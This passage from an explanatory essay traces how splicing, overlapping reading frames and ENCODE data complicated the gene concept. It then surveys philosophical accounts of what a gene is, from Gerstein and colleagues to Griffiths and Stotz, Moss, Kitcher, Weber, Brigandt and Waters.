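The microscope didn't show how the pieces came together. Other researchers had found that infected cells make very long RNA copies of the viral DNA, which start in its left third and end near its right end. Berget and colleagues proposed that the cell cuts the unwanted parts out of such a copy and joins the rest, a process that became known as splicing.

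### Introns and exons

In *Why genes in pieces?*, Gilbert (1978) introduced the terms "intron" for a region that is removed and "exon" for a region that remains in the finished messenger. The transcription unit includes both.

Not all genes in eukaryotic cells, the cells with a nucleus, are split, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says they are. Gilbert wrote in *The Exon Theory of Genes* (1987) that most vertebrate genes have introns, "but not all", and in baker's yeast only about one gene in twenty has any. A gene without introns can still be the continuous coding stretch that biologists expected in the 1960s.

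### Joining the exons in different ways

In 1980 Frederick Alt and colleagues and Philip Early and colleagues showed that cells can make more than one protein from the same antibody gene by joining different exons. A B cell, a type of immune cell, first carries antibodies in its outer membrane and later releases them into the blood. The heavy chain, the larger of the two kinds of protein chain in an antibody, has a different end in each form, but one gene encodes both versions of the chain.

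The two forms share most of their exons. A short stretch directly after the last shared exon encodes the end of the released form, and two exons further along encode a membrane anchor. The cell makes the released form if it ends the RNA before the anchor exons. If the RNA includes them, the cell can cut out the released form's ending and the intron after it, then join the shared exons to the anchor exons. Joining exons in different ways is called alternative splicing.

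Genes of this kind can also give contradictory results in Benzer's cis-trans test. Suppose that cells join a shared exon S to either exon P or exon Q, and that the organism needs both proteins, SP and SQ. A geneticist puts two damaged copies of the gene in one cell:

| Damage in the first copy | Damage in the second copy | Proteins the cell can make | Conclusion from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | SQ from the first, SP from the second | different cistrons |
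| S | P | only SQ | same cistron |
| S | Q | only SP | same cistron |

P and Q are in different cistrons, yet S is in the same cistron as each of them. The lac operator led to the same contradiction, which biologists could resolve by excluding the operator from the gene, because it encodes no product. They cannot exclude S, because it encodes part of both proteins.

### Dscam1 and its 38,016 possible messengers

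The fly gene Dscam1 encodes a protein on the surface of nerve cells. Schmucker and colleagues found that it has four sets of alternative exons, with 12, 48, 33 and 2 members, and that each messenger RNA contains one exon from each set. The cell makes each choice independently, as *May the Odds Be Ever in Your Favor* explains, so there are 12 × 48 × 33 × 2 = 38,016 possible combinations.

This figure counts possible messenger RNAs, and other counts are defensible. *Dscam1 in Pancrustacean Immunity* notes that flies transcribe only 47 of the 48 exons in the second set, which would reduce the total to 37,224. *The evolution of Dscam genes across the arthropods* gives 152,064, more than eleven times the number of genes in the fly, because two further exons can each be present or absent.

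Each form of the protein binds strongly only to copies of itself. A single neuron makes 10 to 50 forms, partly at random, and the combination lets its branches recognise and avoid one another. According to *Exploring perspectives of Dscam for cognitive deficits*, neurons in the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain, did not branch normally in flies with 396 or 576 forms, and had only occasional defects in flies with 1,584. *The modern expansion of Dscam1 isoform diversity in Drosophila* (2025) estimates that a fly needs about 2,000 forms for its neurons to tell their own branches from those of other neurons, down from an earlier estimate of 5,000. But some neurons seem to need more, since the branching of a touch-sensitive neuron became more variable when the number of forms was reduced to 22,176.

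These experiments suggest that the fly needs many different forms of Dscam1, but not that each form has its own function. Describing Dscam1 as a gene with 38,016 functions would therefore be misleading.

### Trans-splicing and RNA editing

In all these cases the finished messenger is still a selection from one continuous stretch of DNA. Two other processes break even this rule.

In trans-splicing, the cell joins pieces of separate RNA molecules. Graveley mentions the worm *C. elegans*, which copies some groups of neighbouring genes into one long RNA, then cuts it into separate messenger RNAs and attaches a short leader from a different RNA to them. The leader encodes no protein, so the protein is still encoded by one stretch of DNA. In the fly gene mod(mdg4), however, some messenger RNAs combine coding exons copied from opposite strands of the DNA.

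In RNA editing, the cell changes individual bases after copying. The gene for GluA2, part of a receptor in the brain, has at one position the triplet CAG, which stands for the amino acid glutamine. An enzyme alters the A in the RNA so that the ribosome reads the triplet as CGG, which stands for arginine. Nearly all GluA2 in the adult brain has arginine there, which keeps calcium from passing through the receptor. Knowing the DNA sequence and which exons the cell used would not be enough to predict this protein.

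### How many variants become working proteins?

Antibodies and Dscam1 show that alternative splicing can matter a great deal, but they don't show how often it does. About 95 per cent of human genes with several exons produce alternatively spliced RNA. *Re-evaluating the impact of alternative RNA splicing on proteomic diversity* (Manuel, Guilloy and colleagues, 2023) reports shares of 61 per cent in the fruit fly, 25 per cent in *C. elegans* and 3 per cent in a green alga. Complex animals may have higher shares because they need more kinds of protein. Splicing also goes wrong, however, and natural selection may be too weak in some species to remove mutations that cause harmless or slightly harmful variants. RNA data alone cannot show which explanation is right, because cells also make faulty messenger RNAs and destroy many of them.

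Researchers therefore look for the proteins, usually by cutting them into short pieces called peptides and identifying these with a mass spectrometer. The variants of a protein have most of their peptides in common, so only a peptide from the part that differs can show that a particular variant exists.

Michael Tress and co-workers are the best-known sceptics. In a 2015 study from this group, *Alternatively Spliced Homologous Exons Have Ancient Origins*, Abascal, Ezkurdia and colleagues combined eight large collections of peptides from more than 100 tissues and cell lines. To limit false matches, they used only peptides that appeared in at least two collections. They detected 12,716 genes, but found more than one splice variant for only 246 of them, about 2 per cent. If the variants of a gene were about equally common, they should have found many more such genes. They concluded that most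 genes have one dominant protein.

The variants they did find were also unusual. About a fifth came from swapping one exon for a similar one, and all of these similar exons arose more than 460 million years ago. Very few of the variants disrupted a functional part of the protein, compared with about two thirds of those in the human gene catalogue. We would expect this pattern if evolution had preserved a few useful variants and most of the others were noise. In their 2017 paper *Alternative Splicing May Not Be the Key to Proteome Complexity*, Tress, Abascal and Valencia extended the argument to protein diversity in general.

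Benjamin Blencowe replied that mass spectrometers miss many rare proteins, and that many of the variant messengers are found attached to ribosomes. Attachment doesn't guarantee a finished protein, however, because cells can destroy a faulty messenger or its unfinished protein while the ribosome is still reading it, as Manuel and colleagues point out.

The point about sensitivity has held up better. In *Global detection of human variants and isoforms by deep proteome sequencing* (2023), Sinitcyn, Richards and colleagues, including Blencowe, cut the proteins of six cell lines with six enzymes instead of the usual one. The enzymes produced different peptides, which together covered about 80 per cent of a typical protein. The researchers looked for peptides that span the joins between exons, in variants that keep the reading frame intact. They detected about 20 per cent of the joins overall,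 but found evidence for about 64 per cent of such splicing events in highly active genes.

In those genes, they detected joins from alternative splicing about as often as joins that all the gene's messengers share. The shared joins must be present in the protein, so failure to detect a join is poor evidence that the variant doesn't exist, which weakens the sceptics' argument from missing peptides. But a gene can have several detectable variants and still make mostly one protein.

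The newest evidence on whether alternative messengers are translated is mixed. Kedan, Zauber and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated landscape of mRNA and protein isoforms*, separated whole proteins from a human cell line by size before cutting them into peptides, which helps show which peptides came from the same protein. They found matching proteins for 43 per cent of 22,022 open reading frames. The figure rose to 70 per cent when they merged reading frames whose proteins were too similar in size to separate and left out those with scarce messengers. They concluded that most of the alternative messengers they could detect are translated.

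The 70 per cent needs some care because the two adjustments reduced the number of reading frames to 9,723, and these include each gene's main form, which is the easiest to find. Kedan and colleagues say the 43 per cent depends on the method. They also found many shorter-than-expected proteins that splicing could not explain. Cells probably make these by starting translation at a different point or by cutting a finished protein, so a gene can have several protein products even without alternative splicing.

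*Long-read proteogenomic atlas of human neuronal differentiation reveals isoform diversity* (2025) predicts 81,745 different proteins from the messenger RNAs of developing human neurons. More than half are new, but the paper reports peptides for only 390 of the new ones. The true number is probably higher, because the study counted a peptide only if it came from a newly predicted part of a protein.

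Even a variant that exists as a protein may do nothing that the main form doesn't. *Alternative Splicing in Tumorigenesis and Cancer Therapy* (2025) applies a stricter test, that a gene must need at least two of its variants to function normally. Fewer than 10 per cent of genes meet it. That figure may rise, since researchers have established the function of few variants, and experiments that remove one variant at a time could miss a case like Dscam1. There is good evidence that cells translate many splice variants of active genes, but not that most of these variants have functions of their own.

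### What is left of "one gene, one polypeptide"

Beadle and Tatum's "one gene, one enzyme" later became "one gene, one polypeptide", where a polypeptide is a single protein chain. This implies that each gene makes only one chain, which the antibody gene disproves as a general rule, whichever side is right about the typical gene. If the sceptics are right, the rule is still a fair approximation for many genes, which make a lot of one chain and little of any other.

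The slogan also implies that each chain comes from one gene. This is much closer to true, with rare exceptions such as mod(mdg4). The chains from one gene are usually versions of the same protein, although the human gene CDKN2A makes two that are unrelated in sequence.

Crick's idea that the order of bases determines the order of amino acids also still holds, but it applies to the finished messenger RNA. The DNA sequence alone doesn't determine which exons that RNA will contain, since a B cell can make both forms of the heavy chain from the same DNA.

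## Overlapping reading frames: one sequence shared by several genes

The antibody gene and Dscam1 make different proteins by joining different exons, and an exon that two variants share adds the same amino acids to both. But ribosomes can read the same bases in two different frames, which produces proteins with unrelated sequences.

### Three proteins from 24 bases

Take the invented RNA sequence AUGGAUGUAUGCCUAAGUGAAUAA. Each of its three frames contains a start signal and, further along, a stop signal:

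| Frame | Start signal at base | Triplets | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | AUG GAU GUA UGC CUA AGU GAA UAA | methionine, aspartic acid, valine, cysteine, leucine, serine, glutamic acid |
| Second | 5 | AUG UAU GCC UAA | methionine, tyrosine, alanine |
| Third | 9 | AUG CCU AAG UGA | methionine, proline, lysine |

The three proteins have 13 amino acids between them, although 24 bases contain only eight triplets if each base is used once.

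Long overlaps are rarer. Three of the 64 possible triplets are stop signals, so a ribosome reading a random sequence would reach one after about 21 triplets on average. Most proteins are much longer than that.

A change to one base can affect one of these proteins, several or none, because different triplets can stand for the same amino acid:

| Change | First protein | Second protein | Third protein |
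|---|---|---|---|
| Base 6, U to C | same (GAU and GAC both give aspartic acid) | lost, because AUG becomes ACG | same |
| Base 12, C to U | same (UGC and UGU both give cysteine) | alanine becomes valine | proline becomes serine |
| Base 12, C to G | cysteine becomes tryptophan | alanine becomes glycine | proline becomes alanine |

### Overlapping triplets

Overlapping genes differ from an overlapping code, in which the triplets for a single protein would overlap. A ribosome using such a code would read the invented sequence as AUG, UGG, GGA and so on, moving one base at a time. Changing one base would then usually alter three neighbouring amino acids in the same protein.

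Crick, Barnett and colleagues rejected this kind of code in *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins* (1961), but credited the main evidence to other researchers, who had used nitrous acid to mutate tobacco mosaic virus. Usually only one amino acid in the virus's protein changed. In the rare cases where two changed, they were not neighbours.

Crick's own evidence for a fixed starting point came from Benzer's virus, T4. His group used mutations in the virus's B cistron that they believed added or removed bases. Adding one base shifts the reading frame for the rest of the gene, and removing one nearby shifts it back. Viruses with two mutations of the same kind failed to grow on strain K in all 14 pairings tested. The group also tested 28 pairings with one mutation of each kind and correctly predicted which 19 would let the virus grow. In the other nine, the shifted stretch contained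 a triplet that the virus could not tolerate, perhaps a stop signal.

Mutants combining three mutations of the same sign also grew, which they took as evidence that the code uses groups of three or a multiple of three. Losick (2025), in *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology*, points out that this evidence was weaker than it looked. Later sequencing showed that one of the "−" mutations, FC1, had added two bases, while the two "−" mutations combined with it had each removed one. The total change was zero, which would restore the frame in a code of any size. The other triple mutants all included FC0, whose sequence is still unknown. Losick finds better evidence in a double mutant that grew, combining FC1 and FC38, which together added three bases. This fits a triplet code but not a code of four or five.

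Crick and colleagues also studied a deletion that removed the boundary between the A and B cistrons. Normally, a frame-shifting mutation in A has no effect on B, but in viruses with the deletion it stopped B from working. Neighbouring genes are therefore independent only if the ribosome starts reading afresh at each one. This account allows a second starting point to lie inside a gene, in another frame.

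### The virus phiX174

PhiX174, a small virus that infects *E. coli*, has such starting points. *Overlapping genes in natural and engineered genomes* (Wright, Molloy and Jaschke, 2021) reports that researchers were puzzled because the virus's proteins seemed to need more coding DNA than it had. Its genome is 5,386 bases long, enough for 1,795 triplets if each base is used once.

Barrell, Air and Hutchison (1976) showed in *Overlapping genes in bacteriophage phiX174* that the virus's gene E lies entirely inside its gene D. Gene E encodes a protein that bursts the host cell, and gene D encodes one that helps assemble the virus's shell. The ribosome reads the two genes in different frames.

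A year later, Sanger, Air and colleagues (1977) published a nearly complete sequence of about 5,375 bases in *Nucleotide sequence of bacteriophage phi X174 DNA*. They identified nine genes, including two pairs that share DNA in different reading frames. In the first pair, gene E lies inside gene D. In the second, gene B, which encodes another assembly protein, lies inside gene A, which the virus needs to copy its DNA.

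Researchers now count 11 products. One addition is the protein of gene K, which overlaps both A and C. The other, A*, comes from a second start signal within gene A, in the same reading frame as the first. A* therefore has the same amino acids as the end of the A protein, but it has a different function.

### Pulling the genes apart

If overlapping genes are separate units that happen to share DNA, the virus should still work when each gene has its own DNA. *A fully decompressed synthetic bacteriophage øX174 genome assembled and archived in yeast* (Jaschke, Lieberman and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of this. The researchers built a virus in which the shared stretches were duplicated and the genes placed one after another. They disabled the leftover start signals without altering the proteins encoded by the surrounding genes. In the new copy of gene D, for example, they changed the start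 signal of E from ATG to ACG, the same change as at base 6 in the invented sequence.

The separated genome was 6,302 bases long, too long to fit properly in the virus's shell. Jaschke and colleagues therefore removed most of gene F, which encodes a coat protein, and put a complete copy of F into the host bacteria.

The separated virus grew when the bacteria made plenty of F. Its plaques, the clear spots left by dead bacteria, averaged 4.1 millimetres across, compared with 4.4 millimetres for the natural virus on the same bacteria. When the bacteria made no F, the separated virus produced no plaques.

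This is good evidence that the overlaps contain no information the virus needs beyond what is in the separate coding sequences. But the researchers did not separate A* from A, which would have been difficult with their method. A* starts at an AUG within A, and AUG is the only triplet for methionine, so changing it to remove the start of A* would also change an amino acid in A.

Plaque size can also miss defects in a virus. In *Genome Modularization Reveals Overlapped Gene Topology Is Necessary for Efficient Viral Reproduction*, Wright, Ruan and colleagues (2020) found that the separated virus attached less well to bacteria and produced substantially fewer new viruses per infected cell, and that the amounts of several essential proteins had changed. Despite the paper's title, these results don't show that the overlap itself makes reproduction efficient. As *A computational model for bacteriophage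 ϕX174 gene expression* (2024) notes, the new order of the genes or accidental changes to regulatory sequences could have caused the defects.

Work on another virus, T7, suggests that such losses can be largely reversed. A version with some of its overlaps removed grew poorly at first. Jaschke and colleagues report that other researchers then let it evolve until it grew nearly as well as the natural virus, while losing only about 35 per cent of the engineered changes.

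### One base, two tumour suppressors

The human locus CDKN2A, on chromosome 9, encodes two tumour suppressors, proteins that restrain cell division and so protect against cancer. One, p16, blocks two enzymes that promote cell division. The other, p14ARF, prevents the breakdown of p53, a protein that can halt division.

The messenger RNAs for the two proteins have different first exons, 1α for p16 and 1β for p14ARF, each with its own starting point for copying. *Chimeras of p14ARF and p16* puts these exons 20,000 bases apart and calls p16 and p14ARF "two overlapping genes". *Molecular Mechanisms of Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma* treats them as two products of one gene.

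Both messenger RNAs continue with the same exon 2, but the ribosome reads it in different frames. Exon 1α contributes 150 coding bases, or 50 triplets, so the first base of exon 2 begins a new triplet in p16. Exon 1β contributes 193, which is 64 triplets and one extra base, so the first base of exon 2 is the second base of a triplet in p14ARF.

*Molecular Characterization of Melanoma Cases in Denmark Suspected of Genetic Predisposition* reports CDKN2A mutations in 13 of 327 people with melanoma at an early age or more than once. Three of the mutations show what a single base change can do:

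| Change | Exon | p16 | p14ARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| G to A at base 103 of the p16 coding sequence | 1α | glycine becomes arginine | same |
| G to A at base 62 of the p14ARF coding sequence | 1β | same | arginine becomes lysine |
| G to T at base 301 for p16, which is base 344 for p14ARF | 2 | glycine becomes tryptophan | arginine becomes leucine |

The mutation in exon 2 changes one base, which alters two proteins. The person has two mutated genes if a gene is the DNA that encodes a particular protein, but only one if it is the locus that databases list under one name. The count also depends on whether "mutated" means altered or damaged, because an exon 2 mutation can alter both proteins and damage only one. *Genetic Alterations in the INK4a/ARF Locus* describes a study of seven changes to p14ARF caused by exon 2 mutations. Only three of them made the protein worse at stabilising p53.

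The distinction matters when researchers want to know which protein's loss causes a cancer. They cannot tell from a family with the exon 2 mutation, because its affected members carry both altered proteins. Families with mutations that affect only one protein are more informative. In the Danish study, one family had four melanoma cases and the p16 change at base 103, and another had nine cases and a mutation that disrupts p14ARF splicing. This suggests that losing either protein can raise melanoma risk, though a few families are not strong evidence.

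### What counts as an overlap

Researchers also disagree about which genes overlap. Wright, Molloy and Jaschke explain that in animals and other eukaryotes, two genes usually count as overlapping if the stretches of DNA initially copied into RNA share at least one base, even in an intron. In bacteria and viruses, the protein-coding sequences must share a base.

The human gene NF1 has three smaller genes inside one of its introns. They overlap NF1 by the eukaryotic definition, but not by the bacterial one. The lac genes Z, Y and A of *E. coli* would also overlap by the eukaryotic definition, because the bacterium copies them into one RNA.

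The choice of definition affects CDKN2A too. *CDKN2A germline alterations and the relevance of genotype-phenotype associations in cancer predisposition* reports that exon 1α lies within an intron of the p14ARF transcript. The mutation at base 103 therefore lies in both genes by the eukaryotic definition, even though it changes only p16.

Counts of overlapping genes based on different definitions are not comparable. Wright and colleagues report that 26 per cent of human protein-coding genes overlap, as do 27 per cent of coding sequences in bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. The similarity is a coincidence, since the human figure includes overlaps in non-coding DNA. For animals, *Non-random retention of protein-coding overlapping genes in Metazoa* reports that about 10 per cent of protein-coding genes overlap, and that the figure is 20 to 60 per cent in studies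 that include non-coding RNAs.

The number of overlaps counted also depends on the minimum length. Most bacterial overlaps between genes on the same strand are only one or four bases long. A typical four-base overlap is ATGA, which contains the start signal of one gene (ATG) and the stop signal of the gene before it (TGA). *Three Novel Antisense Overlapping Genes in E. coli O157:H7 EDL933* excludes these very short overlaps. Schlub and Holmes (2020), in *Properties and abundance of overlapping genes in viruses*, include them, and found that more than half of all viral overlaps are shorter than 10 bases. Even so, 53 per cent of viruses have at least one overlap of 50 bases or more.

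Gene pairs like D and E, which share a long stretch that encodes two proteins, appear to be much rarer outside viruses. Some of this rarity may be an artefact, because standard gene-finding programs don't allow long coding overlaps outside viruses (Wichmann, Scherer and Ardern, 2021, *Biological factors in the synthetic construction of overlapping genes*). Researchers have since found such overlaps in bacteria, archaea and mammals, including one of 603 bases in a strain of *E. coli*. Newly catalogued small reading frames may add more examples.

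### Separate functions on shared DNA

One could argue that overlap affects only where genes are and leaves them intact as units of function. The history of phiX174 supports this. By 1970, before anyone knew that some of its genes shared DNA, virologists had used tests like Benzer's to sort its mutants into at least eight genes, including A, B, D and E. The tests could work on overlapping genes because some mutations damage one protein and leave the other unchanged, as the change at base 6 does in the invented sequence.

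The reply also holds for mutations that damage both proteins. Benzer had mutants damaged in both the A and B cistrons, and nobody concluded that A and B were one cistron. The same reasoning applies to p16 and p14ARF. Their shared exon encodes a different amino acid sequence for each protein, so biologists can describe it as part of two genes.

The reply is less convincing for A and A*. Any mutation that changes an amino acid in A* makes the same change in A, so the two proteins are hard to separate by mutation even though they have different functions.

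Some overlapping genes also depend on each other to work. *The evolution of genes within genes and the control of DNA replication* (2014) describes a relative of phiX174 with a small gene inside a larger one. When researchers removed the small gene's start signal, the virus survived only if they also reduced production of the larger gene's protein. That protein is probably toxic unless the ribosome also translates the small gene.

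The bacterial genes drrA and drrB are a harder case for the reply. Their proteins form a pump that removes the anticancer drug doxorubicin from the cell. Wright and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers disrupted the overlap between the two genes. The cell still made both proteins in normal amounts and moved them to the membrane, but they no longer assembled into a working pump. Proteins from neighbouring genes may assemble correctly only when ribosomes make them close together. If so, the pump depends on how the two genes are arranged as well as on the proteins they encode.

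## The rival gene concepts and the attempts at a new definition

Biologists could treat distant enhancers, alternative exons and shared DNA as exceptions while they studied one gene at a time. The ENCODE project's catalogue of the human genome made this harder. In a pilot phase from 2003 to 2007, ENCODE's members applied many methods to the same 1 per cent of the genome, according to *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)*, so they could study whole regions, including the DNA between known genes.

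### What the ENCODE pilot found

According to *What is a gene, post-ENCODE?* (Gerstein et al., 2007), cells appear to copy most of the genome into RNA, at least initially. Only about half of the spliced RNA that the consortium detected came from known genes.

Researchers also found unexpected start sites when they traced the RNAs of 399 well-studied protein-coding genes back to where copying begins. More than half of these genes had a previously unknown start site upstream of the known one in at least one of 12 tissues. Such sites can be more than 100,000 bases away. Some RNAs began at the start site of a different gene, two or three genes upstream, and so ran across several genes. Many of these long RNAs encode the same protein as the ordinary messenger RNA and differ only in the untranslated region at the front, which ribosomes do not turn into protein.

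As annotators worked through such data, the number of known protein-coding genes hardly changed, but the number of different RNAs per gene kept rising, to an average of 5.4. The sites that control a gene were often closer to another gene than to the one they controlled, and many lay inside genes.

Some of these findings are more secure than others. The consortium measured RNA mostly with arrays, glass slides that carry short pieces of DNA from across a region, and array signals are noisy. Gerstein and colleagues warn that the amount of RNA detected depends heavily on the chosen threshold, and that maps from different experiments sometimes overlap very little. An RNA may also be a by-product with no function. But even the long RNAs alone are a problem for one natural definition of a gene. The organisers of a betting pool on the number of human genes had originally defined a gene as a set of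 transcripts (RNA copies) connected by shared exons. Grouping all overlapping transcripts this way would merge large segments of chromosomes into single genes.

### A gene as a union of sequences

Gerstein and colleagues considered abandoning the gene concept but preferred to revise it. They wanted a definition that let existing genes remain genes, applied to viruses and bacteria as well as animals, expressed one simple idea, allowed people to count genes, and fitted the related terms already in use. They proposed defining a gene as the union of the genomic sequences that encode "a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products".

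Their example is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into three RNAs. After splicing, two of the RNAs yield five proteins between them, and the third yields an RNA that functions without being translated. To find the genes, a biologist traces these six products back to the DNA that encodes them.

The biologist begins by marking the DNA that encodes each product. Three proteins come from different combinations of segments A, B and C, for example A with B, B with C, and A with C. One protein comes from D and another from E. The functional RNA comes from segments X and Y, which share DNA with A and E. Introns, control sequences and untranslated regions encode no part of a final product, so the biologist leaves them out.

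The next step is to merge segments that contribute to overlapping products of the same kind. A, B and C become one gene, even if no segment occurs in all three proteins. D and E remain separate genes. Their messenger RNAs share an untranslated region at the start, but this region no longer belongs to any gene. X and Y form a fourth gene, because "coherent" means that biologists group proteins and RNAs separately.

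Other rules give different totals for the same region:

| Rule | Number of genes | Genes |
|---|---|---|
| One gene for each final product | 6 | one for each protein and one for the RNA |
| Gerstein and colleagues' definition | 4 | A+B+C, D, E, X+Y |
| The same definition, but with proteins and RNAs grouped together | 2 | A+B+C+E+X+Y, D |
| One gene for each set of overlapping transcripts | 1 | the whole region |

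Whether there are two genes or four therefore depends on the requirement of coherence. That requirement is hard to reconcile with how Gerstein and colleagues treat CDKN2A, whose two unrelated proteins share an exon. They count it as one gene, partly because a mutation in the shared DNA can affect both proteins. But a mutation where X overlaps A can also affect two products, and they count two genes in that case.

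The definition also merges genes that biologists have long treated as separate. In the virus phiX174, the overlapping genes D and E would become one gene, and A, B, K and C, which are linked by overlaps, would become another. This conflicts with the aim of letting existing genes remain genes.

Deciding what counts as "functional" takes even more judgement. If the RNA from X and Y does nothing, the region has three genes instead of four. Cells also sometimes copy two neighbouring genes into one RNA and make a fused protein from it. Under the definition, the two genes count as one if the fused protein has a function and as two if it is an accident.

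Gerstein and colleagues accept that they have replaced the question of what a gene is with that of what a function is. They add that proving a product has no function is almost impossible, so the number of human genes may stay uncertain for a long time. Elsewhere, ENCODE uses a wider notion of function. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* includes promoters (the sites where copying starts) and enhancers among ENCODE's "functional elements". Gerstein and colleagues call both "gene-associated" rather than parts of genes.

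### Several concepts in use at once

Griffiths and Stotz, in *Genes in the Postgenomic Era* (2006), distinguish three gene concepts and argue that no single definition can replace the others, because biologists use the word "gene" for different purposes.

An instrumental gene is whatever makes an inherited difference to a trait. Morgan said in his Nobel address that it made no difference to genetic experiments whether the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle, and researchers can still work this way. When they report a "gene for" a psychiatric disorder in some region of a chromosome, they may expect to find a protein-coding sequence there. If the cause turns out to be regulatory DNA, their report is not necessarily mistaken, because something in that region still makes a heritable difference.

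Evolutionary biologists need a similar concept. George Williams defined the gene as "that which segregates and recombines with appreciable frequency". Natural selection can act on enhancers as well as coding sequences, so a theory of evolution that covered only coding sequences would leave out part of what evolves.

A nominal gene is a DNA sequence that databases list as a gene because it resembles the textbook protein-coding gene. The philosopher Richard Burian introduced the term. Nominal genes let researchers in different fields be sure they mean the same sequence, but there is no strict rule for which sequences qualify.

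Thomas Fogle documents this in a chapter of *The Concept of the Gene in Development and Evolution* (Beurton, Falk and Rheinberger, 2000). Biologists treat the human dystrophin gene as one gene, although it has at least seven start sites for copying, which lead to proteins of very different sizes. They also count one gene in silkworms when the cell cuts a single chain of 192 amino acids into five hormones with different functions. Yet some textbook authors recommend counting two genes when alternative splicing produces two very different proteins, and Fogle notes that nobody has specified how different the proteins must be. Biologists emphasise structure in some cases and function in others, and the result usually resembles a traditional gene.

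A postgenomic gene is the set of DNA sequences that a cell uses as templates for a product or group of products. Biologists identify it by starting from the products, as in Gerstein and colleagues' definition. Griffiths and Stotz call such genes "things an organism can do with its genome" and accept that in complicated cases biologists can draw their boundaries in several equally legitimate ways.

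Lenny Moss draws a different distinction, between gene-P and gene-D. A gene-P is essentially the instrumental gene. The P can stand for "phenotype" (an organism's observable traits) or "prediction". A gene-D is a developmental resource, a stretch of DNA that serves as a template for molecules with many possible uses in the body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gene-P need not have a particular sequence, and a gene-D need not have a particular effect on traits.

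Moss warns against combining gene-P and gene-D. A gene-P for blue eyes predicts blue eyes, while a gene-D contains a template for a molecule. Someone who merges the two concepts may conclude that a piece of DNA contains instructions for making blue eyes. But the variant that predicts a trait is often a broken version of a developmental resource. The trait is then what develops without the working resource, and that resource may be no more important to the eye than many others.

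The concepts give different answers about three cases from the earlier sections:

| Concept | Limb enhancer of Sonic hedgehog | Antibody heavy-chain gene, with two spliced forms | Shared exon of CDKN2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental gene, or gene-P | a gene, because its mutations cause inherited extra digits | one gene or several, depending on which mutations have separate effects | a mutation here behaves as one gene, even if it alters both proteins |
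| Nominal gene | not a gene | one gene, because the products are similar | part of one gene in databases that list CDKN2A as a single locus, or of two for biologists who separate very different products |
| Postgenomic gene, as Gerstein and colleagues define it | not a gene, but "gene-associated" | one gene, because the products share exons | part of one gene, because both proteins use the DNA |
| Gene-D | not usually a gene, because it is not a template for a product | one resource with two products | part of one resource with two unrelated products |

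Most of these disagreements are about how to define a gene. A geneticist and a database curator can agree on everything the limb enhancer does and still disagree about whether it is a gene. The exon of CDKN2A is a harder case, because even biologists who share the nominal concept can disagree about it.

It is less clear how closely these concepts match the way biologists think. For *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes*, Stotz, Griffiths and Knight (2004) gave biologists at the University of Sydney a questionnaire to find out whether researchers in different fields think of genes differently, as philosophers and historians had argued. A related paper, *Genes* (Stotz and Griffiths), explains that they turned philosophical analyses of the gene into questions and compared the answers with what the analyses predicted. They aimed to map the variation rather than find the correct definition.

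The results gave "tentative support" to some of the hypotheses about differences between fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the stronger claim that groups from different subfields prefer different gene concepts. The more cautious wording is better, because biologists at one Australian university may not be typical of the profession, and people may use the word "gene" differently in a questionnaire than in the laboratory.

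### How can one word cover all this?

If "gene" has meant so many things, it is puzzling that geneticists with different theories could disagree about genes instead of talking about different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Kitcher's solution is that speakers can fix what a word refers to by describing the thing, relying on how other experts use the word, or picking out something they are handling in an experiment. Kitcher calls the full set of these ways the word's reference potential and treats conceptual change as a change in that set.

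William Bateson's case shows the advantage of this kind of account. Bateson rejected the chromosome theory and thought that recessive traits, which a dominant version of the gene can mask, result from a missing factor. He was wrong on both points, but he and Morgan's group could still debate genes because they did not need a shared description to refer to them.

Kitcher also thinks that the reference potential of "gene" improved as biologists abandoned descriptions that referred to nothing, or to nothing important. This claim is less convincing, because leaving enhancers out of the definition of a gene helps biologists list the templates for proteins but doesn't help them trace inherited traits such as extra digits.

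Marcel Weber avoids this problem by giving up the idea that the word was approaching a single best referent. He describes the reference of "gene" as "floating". It was broad when a gene was anything that behaved in the right way in crosses, and narrowed when geneticists added criteria based on chromosomes. It broadened again to include bacteria and viruses, then narrowed to DNA that determines the sequence of a protein. Weber attributes this to evolution, which produces varied genetic material that biologists can divide into real causal groups in more than one way, and the same is true of species.

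Weber's account fits the history well and does not make genes arbitrary. It also fits the practice of fly geneticists, who often locate a gene by its effects and only then determine its sequence. But Weber does not make clear how far a word's reference can float before people are using two different words that sound alike. The old and new genes partly overlap, which is some reason to treat "gene" as one word, but the limb enhancer lies outside the overlap.

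Ingo Brigandt gives a reason for changing a concept, which reference alone cannot supply. He argues that a scientific concept includes an epistemic goal, meaning what researchers want to predict or explain with it, and that changing the concept is rational if the change serves that goal better. Classical geneticists wanted to predict patterns of inheritance, while molecular biologists wanted to explain how DNA gives rise to RNA and proteins. Biologists were therefore right to narrow the gene concept when they began studying how proteins are made, and plant breeders are right to keep the older one.

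However, biologists with the same goal can still define genes differently. Gerstein and colleagues and the textbook author Benjamin Lewin both wanted to relate DNA to its products. Gerstein and colleagues count one gene where alternatively spliced proteins share DNA, while Lewin, as Fogle reports, argued for one gene per polypeptide. Brigandt's account explains why a breeder and a molecular biologist use different concepts, but it doesn't determine which of these two definitions to use.

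### What determines the product?

Kenneth Waters tries to define each use of the word "gene" precisely. In *Genes Made Molecular* (1994), he bases the classical concept on the principle that differences in genes cause differences in traits. This fits Johannsen's remark that breeders see only differences, and it doesn't require a gene to make a trait by itself. Waters defines the molecular gene by the product under discussion. Under this definition, a gene is a gene for a particular linear sequence in a particular product, made under particular conditions in the cell.

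This rule removes much of the ambiguity. One set of DNA bases is the gene for p16 and another is the gene for p14ARF, and the two sets can share an exon. Introns are part of the gene if the product of interest is the RNA before splicing, but not if it is the protein.

Use of "exon" has followed the same pattern. Griffiths and Stotz searched the web in early 2005 and found 26 definitions. Sixteen limited exons to coding sequences, five also allowed them in untranslated regions, and five were unclear. They connect the broader use to the growing number of researchers who study RNA rather than protein.

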